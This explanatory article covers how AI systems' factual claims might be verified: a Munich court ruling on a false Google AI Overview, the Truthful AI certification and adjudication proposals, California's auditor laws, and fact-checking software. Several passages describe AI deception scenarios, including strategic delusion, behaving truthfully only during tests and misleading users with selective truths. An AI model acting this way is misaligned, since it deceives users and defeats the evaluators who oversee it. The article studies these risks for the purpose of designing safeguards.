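# Verifying what AI systems say, and the risk of creating an arbiter of truth

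## What it means to verify what an AI system says

Verifying what an AI system says means having a person or another program test its factual claims. This is needed because language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search summaries, write fluent text on almost any subject, and their false sentences look just like true ones. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed independent verifiers, which would test such claims and in some versions certify whole systems as reliable. The main worry, an old one, is that a body with the power to rule statements true or false may make mistakes that nobody can correct, or may come under the control of people who want particular answers.

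A German court case from 2026 illustrates most of what verifying an AI system's statements involves. On 20 January that year, a Google search for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" (which Google's autocomplete suggested) brought up an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google places above its list of links. The summary began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed signs of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and ended with advice for victims. The first source it linked to was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

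The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at the email address they had used and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced much the same text. On 28 May the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making eight claims about the publishing house or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*.

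News reports such as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dealt mostly with whether liability law should treat an AI summary like a list of links. But the judges also had to consider the more basic question of who could show that the answer was false, to whom, and with what consequence.

Anyone who ran the search could have opened the link and found an article about another firm. That would have shown that the answer was unsupported, but not that it was false, since the publisher might still have had dealings with the dubious company that the article didn't mention. Google could have automated the same comparison, and the judges noted that it had not done so even after the complaints. The publisher knew its own business, so it could deny the connection outright, and it did so in a sworn statement, but it needed the court to make Google change anything.

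### Claims, verifiers and verdicts

A claim here is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. LG München I drew nearly the same distinction between factual assertions, which are open to proof, and opinions, which cannot be true or false. The distinction is not clean in practice. The judges classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion but still forbade it because the facts it rested on were untrue.

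A verifier tests a claim made by an AI system and gives a verdict, for instance that the claim is supported, contradicted or undecided. The verifier can be a person, body or program, but it must be separate from the system that made the claim. In adjudication, a verifier judges a statement or a system after deployment because someone has challenged it, as the Munich court did. In certification, a verifier tests the whole system against a standard of truthfulness before the public can use it.

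A verdict can differ from the facts, and the Munich judges were unusually open about this. They treated the link to the dubious company as untrue "for procedural purposes" because the publishers had sworn that no link existed and Google had offered nothing of substance against them. The summary had also said that the publishers demanded payment from customers who had already paid, and that they failed to unlock digital content that customers had bought. Claims like these damage a reputation, so German law required Google to show that they were true. Google pointed to negative customer reviews, but the judges ruled against it because reviews by unknown users do not establish that their contents are true.

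The judges let stand one claim from the summary, which linked the publishers to a debt-collection business. They did not think that working with a debt collector was damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. Nobody had shown that the claim was true either. When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Any verifier that has to answer yes or no needs a rule for such cases, whether or not its designers write it down.

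### Truthfulness and honesty

So far the test has been whether a statement matches the world. One could instead ask whether the speaker believes it, which is closer to how people judge each other. The most thorough treatment of the choice is by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long paper from a group based mainly at Oxford that proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems and institutions to enforce them. They define three properties:

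- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, for every S, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, for every S, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and all its beliefs are true. An honest system with false beliefs can still state falsehoods. A system that believes nothing and never speaks has all three properties, so a useful standard must also require answers. These definitions are strict. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, and they would penalise only negligent falsehoods, which AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

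Their main reason for not settling for honesty is a failure they call strategic delusion. They illustrate it with a system that reports whether something is a bird or a plane. Suppose it is a plane, but training rewards the system for answering "bird" and punishes it for stating what it does not believe. The system can give up the reward and answer "plane", or it can come to believe that the thing is a bird. In the second case, it passes every honesty check and still misinforms everyone who asks. The two incentives together are enough to push training toward the false belief, even if no one planned it. A developer could also do this on purpose, and might even install the false belief only for the moments when it is useful.

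Honesty is also hard to test in practice, because nobody has a settled way to establish what an AI system believes, or whether "belief" is the right word for what goes on inside it. A developer who wanted to escape an honesty test could also build a system that is especially hard to interpret. Large systems with many parts raise another problem, which Evans and colleagues compare to a company spokesperson sincerely repeating something that her colleagues know to be false. The company has arguably lied, even though she has not. A truthfulness standard makes it possible to hold the company accountable without first finding out who knew the statement was false.

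They prefer truthfulness as the standard, though they expect that certifying systems as honest could be a useful part of a wider one. A verifier can check honesty by comparing a statement with the system's belief, without having any view about birds and planes, but it needs such a view to check truthfulness. Choosing truthfulness therefore raises the worry about an arbiter of truth, because somebody has to decide what is true.

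### Three things one might verify

ABP Live quoted a Google spokesperson as saying, in response to the ruling, that the company invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews to ensure that "the vast majority of answers" are accurate. Comparing that statement with the judgment helps to distinguish three things that might be verified.

The judgment concerned individual statements. To test a statement, a verifier needs evidence about it, which here means the linked article and the sworn denial.

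The phrase about the vast majority of answers concerns the system's general reliability. The Munich verdict is almost no evidence of that reliability, since a system that is right 99 times in 100 can still defame a publisher. To measure reliability, a verifier would have to draw a sample of answers, judge each one, and say how large a share counts as a vast majority. It would also have to keep doing so, because the system's answers change. By the time of the hearing, searches about the publisher brought up new summaries, which warned readers not to confuse it with the dubious firm. Google argued that the danger had passed, but the judges disagreed because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the old text again.

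The claim that Google invests heavily in quality is a developer's claim about its own conduct. Confirming it would require budgets and internal records, not just more sampled answers. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) examined claims of this kind, along with developers' claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of what they build. They observed that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had few means of telling whether the companies kept to them. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true one can assess with evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof that a technical claim holds, given certain assumptions.

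Much of the report by Brundage and colleagues lists ways to get the evidence. Some are institutional, such as third-party audits and rewards for people who find flaws. Others involve software, such as audit trails that record how a developer built and deployed a system, or hardware, such as precise measurement of the computing power a project used. They compare this with aviation, where passengers trust aircraft because of the norms, laws and institutions around them rather than the manufacturers' publicity. They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

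This section covers both the single statements an AI system makes and its general reliability. Developers' conduct matters particularly because a verifier that tests a system before release usually has to trust the developer to give the public the same system.

### Why anyone wants a verifier

The most obvious reason people can't check every AI answer before it is shown is volume. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* gives Google's own figure of two billion people who use AI Overviews each month, and cites a study that found about nine percent of the answers wrong. Both figures are second-hand, and multiplying them would not give the number of wrong answers, because the first counts people and the second is a share of answers. Even if the true error rate were a tenth of that, human checkers would still have too many answers to read.

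Users could in principle check AI output themselves, and Google told the Munich court that they know not to trust it blindly. The judges rejected this defence. They reasoned that a summary that reads as a complete answer gives people no reason to look further, and that the chance of a reader finding the truth elsewhere does not excuse a false statement. They added that summaries would be markedly less useful if people had to check them all. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* puts this point a little more strongly, saying the summaries would be pointless.

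People's behavior seems to support the judges' view. Engadget reports that about one percent of users click on a source link after reading an overview. It also cites an analysis in which the linked source did not support 56 percent of the *correct* answers. If that is right, readers who follow the links will often doubt a true answer.

The publishers had a motive to complain and could see the false answer by running the search themselves. German courts have so far relied on people in that position. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. In another Hamburg case, the court required Google to act once the affected business had concretely proved the falsehood, according to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026). This approach works badly for the many false answers that have no obvious victim, or whose victims never learn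 they were misinformed. Private conversations make the problem worse because, as Evans and colleagues point out, a chatbot could tell a falsehood only to the people who know least about a topic and give experts the truth, so the people able to expose the falsehood would never see it.

They also argue that people who cannot tell truths from falsehoods can only disbelieve the falsehoods by disbelieving the truths as well. If the nine percent figure is accurate, a reader who cannot sort a hundred answers can either believe them all and accept nine falsehoods, or believe none and lose 91 truths. A verifier that sorts them even moderately well would help this reader a good deal.

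Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but a single multiplication shows whether a proposed pair is correct. The Munich summary was a bit like this. Google's system had to find relevant pages, select from them and combine them, but a checker could catch the worst error just by reading the first linked page and looking for the publisher's name.

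This advantage has limits. Comparing an answer with its sources shows whether it follows from them, but the sources may be wrong, as the judges suspected of the customer reviews. Some claims also require checks beyond reading the sources. To test the claim that a firm never answers its telephone, someone has to call it, probably more than once. And as AI systems come to know more than the people who check them, human judgment may become a poor test of what they say. Evans and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hunter-gatherer trying to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

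### The central difficulty

Suppose a verifier catches eight of the nine false answers in that hundred and wrongly rejects five of the 91 true ones. These numbers are made up, but not especially harsh. A reader who follows the verifier's verdicts accepts 87 answers, one of which is false. That is a great improvement and a good reason to stop checking, but the remaining false answer now has the verifier's approval. Five of the thirteen rejected answers are true, and few people will look at them again.

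Even careful design cannot eliminate errors, because nobody has full knowledge of what is true. As Evans and colleagues write, "every mechanism we can specify would make errors". A verifier that everyone ignores does little harm or good. As more people and AI systems rely on its verdicts, each mistake spreads further and fewer people have reason to look for it, while control of the verifier becomes more valuable. The extreme case is an arbiter of truth, an authority whose verdict settles what may be said or believed and which nobody can in practice challenge. A verifier could become one through political capture or because old mistakes became the standard for new verdicts. The Munich court is far from being such an arbiter, since its order covers what one company may state about two publishers, and a higher court can overturn it.

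## Certifying AI systems and judging their statements

The Munich court needed about four months, two sworn parties and a hearing to rule on a handful of claims about one publisher. Evans and colleagues wanted a scheme that could handle AI statements in general, and theirs combines certification before release with adjudication afterwards. Both need a way to decide whether a single statement is a negligent falsehood, so the test for that comes first.

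### The test for a negligent falsehood

Before judging a statement, someone has to settle what it claims. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. Evans and colleagues would score each reading for accuracy, weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way, and add up the weighted scores. If nine in ten listeners would think of height, and that reading scores 1 while the other scores 0, the sentence gets 0.9. A long answer would first have to be split into separate claims. Evans and colleagues would also keep interpretation separate from judging, partly so that all the judges assess the same claims.

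In the next step, called the ground truth process, evaluators decide whether a claim is unacceptably likely to be false. Despite the name, the result is an estimate. The evaluators may use everything known about the matter, including facts that emerged after the AI system made the claim. They also consider how the system phrased it. For example, "It will happen around 2pm" can pass if the event starts at 2:10, while a claim that is 60 percent likely to be true may fail if the system presented it as certain.

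The paper leaves open who the evaluators should be. They could be a small group of experts, a large scattered group like Wikipedia's editors, the traders in a prediction market (where people bet on the answer), AI systems, or some mixture. On some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, informed people disagree so much that evaluators cannot agree on even a rough probability. In those cases, they would penalise only overconfident answers.

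A claim that fails this step is a violation only if the evaluators also show that an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. It might not have been able to if the evidence was not yet available or the subject was too hard for the AI of the day. Two rules are meant to stop companies from abusing this excuse. First, if a developer or owner should have given the system some information and did not, they are responsible as if the system had known it. Second, the test ignores how capable the particular system was, since otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one, or one that merely looked weak.

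Evans and colleagues offer two ways to establish negligence. One is to put other AI systems with a similar purpose in as similar a situation as possible and compare their answers. In their example, a system that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, one of the kinds found in sunlight. If almost all other sales systems give a much more truthful answer about the same hats, or say they don't know, the claim was negligent.

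This comparison is hard to make in a new line of business, or in one that a single system dominates. It also fails when every system has the same incentive. If all hat-selling systems earn more by exaggerating, they may all exaggerate, and all would pass the comparison. The evaluators could build their own hat seller as a baseline, but they would have to decide how strongly it should promote hats, and doing this for every trade would be expensive.

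The other way is for evaluators to give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, which for a clear factual claim is the probability that it is true. They also train a group of AI systems to approximate these scores, and limit the group's computing resources so that it makes a fair benchmark. A statement is a negligent falsehood if the evaluators' score and the benchmark's score both fall below a set threshold. The same group can serve many trades because its systems only judge statements and never have to sell anything. However, evaluators may struggle to score single statements consistently, and may find it easier to say which of two answers is better.

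Suppose the threshold is 0.3 (this number and the scores below are invented). The evaluators obtain a laboratory report showing that UVA, the other main kind of ultraviolet in sunlight, passes straight through the hat. Most of the ultraviolet that reaches the ground is UVA, so "almost all" is not even roughly right, and they score the claim 0.05. The benchmark systems get only the product information that the seller had. It mentions UVB and nothing else, which makes the claim look doubtful, and they score it 0.15. Both scores are below 0.3, so the seller's claim is a negligent falsehood. Slightly different facts can change the verdict:

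| Situation | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product information mentions only UVB | 0.05 | 0.15 | Negligent falsehood |
| The supplier's data sheet wrongly promises full protection, and a later test disproves it | 0.05 | 0.80 | Probably false, but not negligent |
| The seller relies on sound evidence that the benchmark systems fail to understand | 0.85 | 0.20 | No violation |
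| The seller says only that the hat blocks UVB | 0.97 | 0.95 | No violation |

In the second case, the shop would still be responsible if it had the test results all along and withheld them from its sales system. The third case shows one reason for requiring two low scores. A system that interprets the evidence more accurately than the benchmark should not be penalized for it, provided the evaluators can see that the system is right.

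Raising the threshold makes the standard stricter, as does replacing the benchmark systems with better ones, since they will detect more falsehoods. Evans and colleagues like this because they want to start with lenient standards and tighten them as the technology improves.

Running the whole procedure on every statement would cost far too much, so one proposal is to use several tiers. Cheap public software could handle mildly suspicious statements, and the hardest cases would get a full investigation, perhaps by a panel of experts or a jury of randomly chosen people with time to learn the subject. The lower tiers would be used to predict what a full investigation would find, and uncertain cases would move up to a higher tier.

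### Testing a whole system

An adjudicator only has to judge one statement, but a certifier has to predict how a system will behave in future conversations. The obvious method is to sample conversations and count the negligent falsehoods. If a system produces one negligent falsehood per thousand answers, a certifier who checks 1,000 answers still has a 37 percent chance of finding none. Lowering that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 answers. Checking that many for every new version of every system would require software to do at least part of the judging.

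How the certifier counts falsehoods also matters. If it counts them per claim, a developer can improve the result by padding answers with obvious truths. If it averages accuracy scores, many half-truths can outweigh an outright lie. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring how false each claim is as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger value of a gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. With a = 1, ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 add up to 5, while one outright lie with an accuracy of 0 counts as 1. With a = 4, the ten half-truths add up to only 0.625, and the lie still counts as 1.

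The sample must also resemble real use. If the people or programs that conduct the test behave differently from ordinary users, a system could be truthful during the test and untruthful afterwards. A developer might even arrange this deliberately. Evans and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them.

Certifiers could search for the worst falsehoods they can get a system to produce. It is probably too strict to require that a system never produce a negligent falsehood on any input, because deep learning systems behave erratically on some inputs. A weaker standard would require that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. To test this, a program could ask follow-up questions and present contrary evidence after each false answer, and the certifier could check whether the system changes its answer. With enough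 access, a certifier could also check whether training rewarded lying, or whether claims the system gives a 70 percent probability turn out true about 70 percent of the time.

Certification doesn't help users if the developer then releases a different system. Proving to a distant user which software a machine is running is a known problem in computer security, called remote attestation. Evans and colleagues knew of no general solution that did not require trusting some part of the software or hardware. An imperfect alternative is to audit companies periodically and withdraw the certificate from any that switched systems. A user, or a program acting for the user, could then check which company deployed the system, whether a well-known body had certified one of its systems, and whether the company had ever lost a certificate.

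Adjudication avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests because it deals with real conversations. But someone has to keep a record of those conversations and their context, which has obvious costs for privacy, and users have to notice that something is wrong. The following comparison draws mostly on the paper's own list of requirements and risks:

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
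| Access | Comprehensive access to the system before release | Records of statements and their context |
| Technical needs | A method for assessing the truthfulness of a whole system | Fast assessment of many single statements, with local evidence where necessary |
| Sanctions | Refusal or loss of a certificate, which matters only if uncertified systems get worse treatment | Penalties for violations, or loss of a certificate |
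| Main danger | Certifiers obstruct new designs that they cannot evaluate, or demand "brainwashed" systems | Poor verdicts stifle original ideas, or a captured body censors individual claims |

Of the dangers in the last row, a censoring adjudicator would be easier to spot than a certifier who approved only systems trained to hold certain views. The adjudicator would leave a record of verdicts on particular claims, and people could dispute each one. The certifier would leave less to dispute, because the approved systems would never make the unwelcome claims.

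Evans and colleagues think combining the two institutions might work best, since each can catch things the other misses. They also suggest a third organisation, similar to a consumer protection group, that would try to prompt systems already in use into stating falsehoods and publish what it found. It could catch a developer who had switched systems after certification and bring cases to the adjudicator that no user had noticed.

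### Optional and mandatory standards

Under an optional standard, developers seek a certificate to show customers. The certifying body might also hear complaints about certified systems and withdraw certificates. This works only if customers care enough about truthfulness to prefer a certified system.

A mandatory standard covers every system in a domain. The domain might be an app store, one use in one industry (the paper's example is AI sales in the travel business) or a whole country, with licensed exceptions for people such as researchers who study systems that lie. Users would not have to look for certificates, which helps because most of them probably wouldn't. But a badly designed standard does more harm in a larger domain.

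Enforcement also depends on how many capable systems there are. If a few companies control them all, a government can regulate those companies, or an app store can refuse their products. If many groups can build or copy such systems, some will operate beyond the reach of a country's laws, and some customers will want a system that lies for them. Evans and colleagues suggest that platforms which admit only systems that meet a standard might work even then, which would give users some protection while they stayed on the platform.

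### When the evaluators know less than the system

The scheme works only if the evaluators understand a subject at least as well as the system does. Suppose a system claims that a new compound is harmless, and none of the evaluators can tell whether that is right. If they penalise the claim, the public loses whatever the system has discovered. If they accept it without being able to check it, the system can lie freely about the subjects on which people most need its help.

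In 2021, Evans and colleagues did not consider this an immediate problem, because a group of human experts with enough time could outperform AI on almost all questions. That is no longer a safe assumption. They saw two options for subjects where AI outperforms the experts. Certifiers could verify that developers had used a training method known to produce truthful systems, or use AI systems they already trusted to evaluate others.

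Both ideas depend on truthfulness carrying over from questions people can check to questions they can't, which nobody has yet established. The paper calls it very unclear whether training would achieve this. A system could just as well learn to be truthful only when someone is able to check. A trusted AI evaluator has the same problem, since it would presumably have to earn that trust on questions people can check.

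### Truth and credibility

Even where the evaluators are competent, one can object that the standard rewards credibility, meaning acceptability to the evaluators, rather than truth. Evaluators have no direct access to the facts, so they compare a statement with their own best judgement. A developer whose system has to pass will train it to satisfy that judgement. Calling this credibility "truthfulness" may lead people to trust it too much.

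If the laboratory in the hat example made a mistake and the hat does block UVA, the seller's claim that it blocks almost all ultraviolet is true, but the evaluators still score it 0.05. The benchmark offers little protection, because its systems learned from the evaluators' scores and are likely to have picked up some of their mistakes. The seller has therefore committed a violation by telling the truth. The paper's definitions allow this, because the full name of the offence is a "negligent suspected-falsehood", and a suspected falsehood can be true. Every hat seller under the standard then has a reason to tell customers something false about this hat.

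The objection also covers misleading statements that evaluators would pass. A sales system can mention that customers love this hat for beach holidays, which may well be true, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion about sunburn. It can also say that it has no information about UVA to a customer who assumes that a knowledgeable seller would mention any problem. If training removes the false statements but the system still earns rewards for sales, it may just mislead people in these other ways. Customers might then be worse off, because the certificate has made them less suspicious.

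Evans and colleagues can accept much of this. They want evaluators to treat many verdicts as provisional, keep re-examining them, and undo penalties where possible if a claim turns out to be true. They would reserve the heaviest sanctions for claims that any well-informed person would call obviously far from the truth, which are the claims a competent evaluator is least likely to misjudge.

They propose countering misleading truths by asking more questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A customer could ask the hat seller, "Would I change my mind about this hat if I researched it for a day?" Or she could ask whether a well-known firm of auditors would consider the last few minutes of conversation misleading. If the firm has a public record of such judgements, the answer can be checked, so the seller cannot safely lie, and refusing to answer would look suspicious. This only helps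 a customer who already has doubts, because one who is happily picturing herself on the beach has no reason to ask.

The objection seems correct that the standard measures credibility rather than truth. It applies equally to courts, and the Munich judges acknowledged this when they called a link untrue "for procedural purposes". How much the objection matters depends on how often credibility and truth differ, which should be rare for clear, easily checked falsehoods and common for disputed science. It also limits what a certifier can honestly claim. A certifier may be able to show that evaluators rarely catch a system in a clear falsehood, but most people would take "this system tells the truth" to mean more than that.

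### A legal duty to tell the truth

Another approach is to place a legal duty on companies instead of creating a certifying body. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024) explore this in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be minor, but Wachter and her colleagues expect the damage to science, education and shared knowledge to accumulate.

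They looked for a duty of truth in European human rights law and in EU legislation on AI, online platforms and product liability, and found only limited duties in particular sectors. They propose a broader duty for providers of both specialised and general-purpose language models. They draw on the duties of scientists, educators, archives and libraries, and on an earlier German case that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Providers would have to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

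Under such a duty, no official body would have to declare a system truthful. A court or regulator would presumably ask whether the provider had done enough. A dispute would still somewhat resemble certification, because anyone accusing a provider of neglect would have to produce some of the system's answers and persuade a judge that they were false. But the judge would rule only on the answers in that case, not on the system as a whole.

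The two proposals also target different falsehoods. Evans and colleagues would begin with severe ones, while careless speech is mostly subtle and would often pass their early standards. Evaluators are also most likely to disagree or be wrong about subtle errors. A duty of care suits these errors better than a pass-or-fail verdict, because a provider can show that it took reasonable steps even if nobody can settle every fact. But a duty of care is less useful to someone reading a particular answer, since that answer can still be wrong after the provider has taken every reasonable step.

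### Licensed verifiers and the California laws

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to test AI systems. In the basic model, the government decides what outcomes it wants from these systems, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and IVOs write detailed criteria and test systems against them. Developers who pass receive a seal to show customers or some other benefit, perhaps better protection in court. The government supervises the IVOs and can take their licences away. In principle, the outcome could be a maximum rate of negligent falsehoods, and an IVO would then be a certifier of the kind that Evans and colleagues describe.

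California has put the term into law, but its version differs a good deal from this model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 covers IVOs, and its companion, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the organisation Fathom as the source of the IVO bill.

SB 813 lost much of its original content before it was enacted. If the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* is right, an early version would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. A later version, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for compliance with existing law and "advanced safety" standards for systems that substantially exceeded it. The enacted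 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the commission nor the protection from lawsuits.

Under that text, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must show that they are competent and independent of the companies they assess, and must propose the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must determine when to suspend or remove an IVO, for instance over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or poor cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods.

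The law sets no outcomes for AI systems to achieve. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and systems that pass get no official seal. The agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A developer who commissions an audit gets one modest benefit. If someone later sues over harm from the system, the audit's use of a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, but it does not decide the case.

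AB 1405 regulates the people who carry out such audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit. Their reports must state what the auditors could not examine, which is useful because a clean report means little if they saw only part of the system. The audited company receives the report, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet some of the requirements by following their own profession's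 rules.

Neither law mentions the truthfulness of AI outputs. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor might check a company's conduct, such as whether it has a required safety procedure and follows it, but the definition doesn't cover whether its chatbot answers ordinary factual questions correctly.

Auditors or IVOs could still assess truthfulness indirectly. If California passed a law that required companies to have controls against false answers, registered auditors could assess those controls. SB 813 also refers to "the risks posed by an AI system" without listing them, so an IVO could propose to measure factual inaccuracy as one of them. The agency would have to accept the method as part of the IVO's qualifications, and developers could still ignore it.

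More demanding laws may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and described the two laws as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. If legislators later make audits compulsory, the bodies California designates now could become much more powerful without any change in how the state chose them.

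### One verifier or a market of them

The versions of SB 813 also reflect a disagreement about how much to centralise. The proposed commission would have written the standards for everyone, and private auditors would have applied them. The enacted law lets each IVO applicant propose its own methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is qualified.

With a single standard, every certificate means the same thing. In a market, the developer usually chooses the verifier, and a verifier that fails too many systems may lose customers to a more lenient one. Licensing is meant to prevent this, but the government can exclude bad verifiers only if it can tell them from good ones. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a version of this problem when it opposed AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a legislative hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill "premature"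 because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and warned that a registry without them would produce inconsistent audits and distrust.

Supporters at the same hearing compared AI auditors with financial ones. The head of the Transparency Coalition said businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group, supported AB 1405 and SB 813 together as "complementary measures". The comparison with accounting is a good argument for registering auditors and requiring them to be independent. It gives less reason to expect consistent audits, because accountants share detailed rules about what counts as income or debt, and no comparable rules exist for deciding when a chatbot's answer is unacceptably likely to be false.

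The lack of agreed methods is also the best reason to want several verifiers. Nobody knows yet which tests work, and competing bodies can try different ones. If one body is careless or comes under political control, developers and users can switch to another. Critics would have a much better reason to call a country's only verifier a Ministry of Truth.

Evans and colleagues do not choose between industry bodies and central regulation. They would like to see experiments in small domains first, because a scheme designed "from our armchairs" is likely to miss something important. They also point out that several standards could coexist. A strict standard could certify systems that mostly avoid controversial subjects, while a looser one could allow systems to discuss them with suitable caveats. People might reasonably trust the strict standard more.

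Competition between verifiers looks easier to manage for the audits California has in mind than for judgments about what is true. Two auditors who disagree about whether a company followed its own procedures can check its records. If two verifiers disagree about a disputed medical claim, there may be no such record, and each developer can seek certification from whichever verifier accepts what its system already says. Appointing a single verifier would prevent this, but its mistakes would affect every developer.

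## Checking a claim against evidence by software

Certifiers and adjudicators would both have to leave much of the checking to software. Most programs for the job split an answer into separate claims, look for evidence about each one, and count how many claims the evidence supports. Suppose a chatbot writes this paragraph (an invented example):

> Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1922 for his theory of relativity. He moved to the United States in 1933 and lived in Princeton until his death.

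Most of it is right, but Einstein won the prize mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect, not relativity. It was the 1921 prize, which he received in 1922. A good verifier should catch the first mistake and handle the second sensibly.

### From a paragraph to claims

The software first has a language model split the paragraph into short claims that each contain one piece of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method in *FActScore* (2023) and tried it on machine-written biographies. They split sentences because a sentence is often only partly right. In about 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences, some facts had support and others didn't.

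The Einstein paragraph gives seven claims:

1. Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. Einstein was born in 1879.
3. Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics.
4. Einstein won the prize in 1922.
5. Einstein won the prize for his theory of relativity.
6. Einstein moved to the United States in 1933.
7. Einstein lived in Princeton until his death.

The splitter could easily turn claim 5 into "Einstein developed the theory of relativity". That is true, so the paragraph's worst mistake would disappear before the software checked any evidence. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ran into a similar problem with a system for solving mathematics problems. The verifier had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model it was checking also chose what to send it, and sometimes sent the wrong subproblem.

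Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so the software replaces "he" with a name. Suppose the chatbot had just mentioned Niels Bohr, who did win the 1922 physics prize. If the software mistakenly replaced "he" with "Bohr" instead of "Einstein", it would find strong evidence for a claim the chatbot never made.

One way to reduce these errors is to check whole sentences instead of splitting them into smaller claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that does this for long AI-written research reports, after reading the whole report for context. A sentence fails if any part of it fails, so the sentence about the prize would fail even though Einstein did win the physics prize.

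### Finding the evidence

FActScore looks for evidence in Wikipedia. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on testing language models for made-up content, describes web search as a compromise between accuracy, accessibility and timeliness.

This takes a lot of searching. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, counted up to thirteen calls per claim in SAFE. Two calls to a language model make the claim self-contained and check that it is relevant, five more write search queries, five go to Google, and one produces the verdict. SAFE handles every claim separately, so it would look up Einstein's Nobel Prize for each of claims 3, 4 and 5. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAFE averaged 107 searches per answer, while their own system, EAVer, averaged about three. EAVer groups related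 claims, searches only when the model is unsure, and keeps notes that it can use for later claims.

More searching does not help if the source being searched lacks the evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, that human annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven cases the annotators had done so because Wikipedia did not mention the fact. For example, they rejected the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the film *Cleopatra* because neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. In three other cases the annotators had made a mistake, typically because the fact was on a page about something else. In one case Wikipedia was wrong, and the news article it cited did not support its statement.

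Software can find a relevant page and still take the wrong answer from it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of Einstein's Nobel Prize, which he received in 1922. A search brings up pages that mention both 1921 and 1922, and software can easily pick the wrong year. EAVer's final verdicts were right for 85 percent of the claims it had rated high-confidence and 80 percent of the low-confidence ones, but only 67 percent of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is probably because half-familiar claims lead to broad searches, while obscure names lead to precise ones.

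Circular evidence is harder to notice. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) wrote software that traces the numbers in AI-written research papers back to the experiment files. During development, they found that the software had indexed the papers themselves as evidence, so a number could be used to verify itself. They could fix this because they had all the files and knew which program had written them. On the open web, someone may copy a chatbot's false claim onto a page that a verifier later finds, and the page may not show where the claim came from.

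### Verdicts and scores

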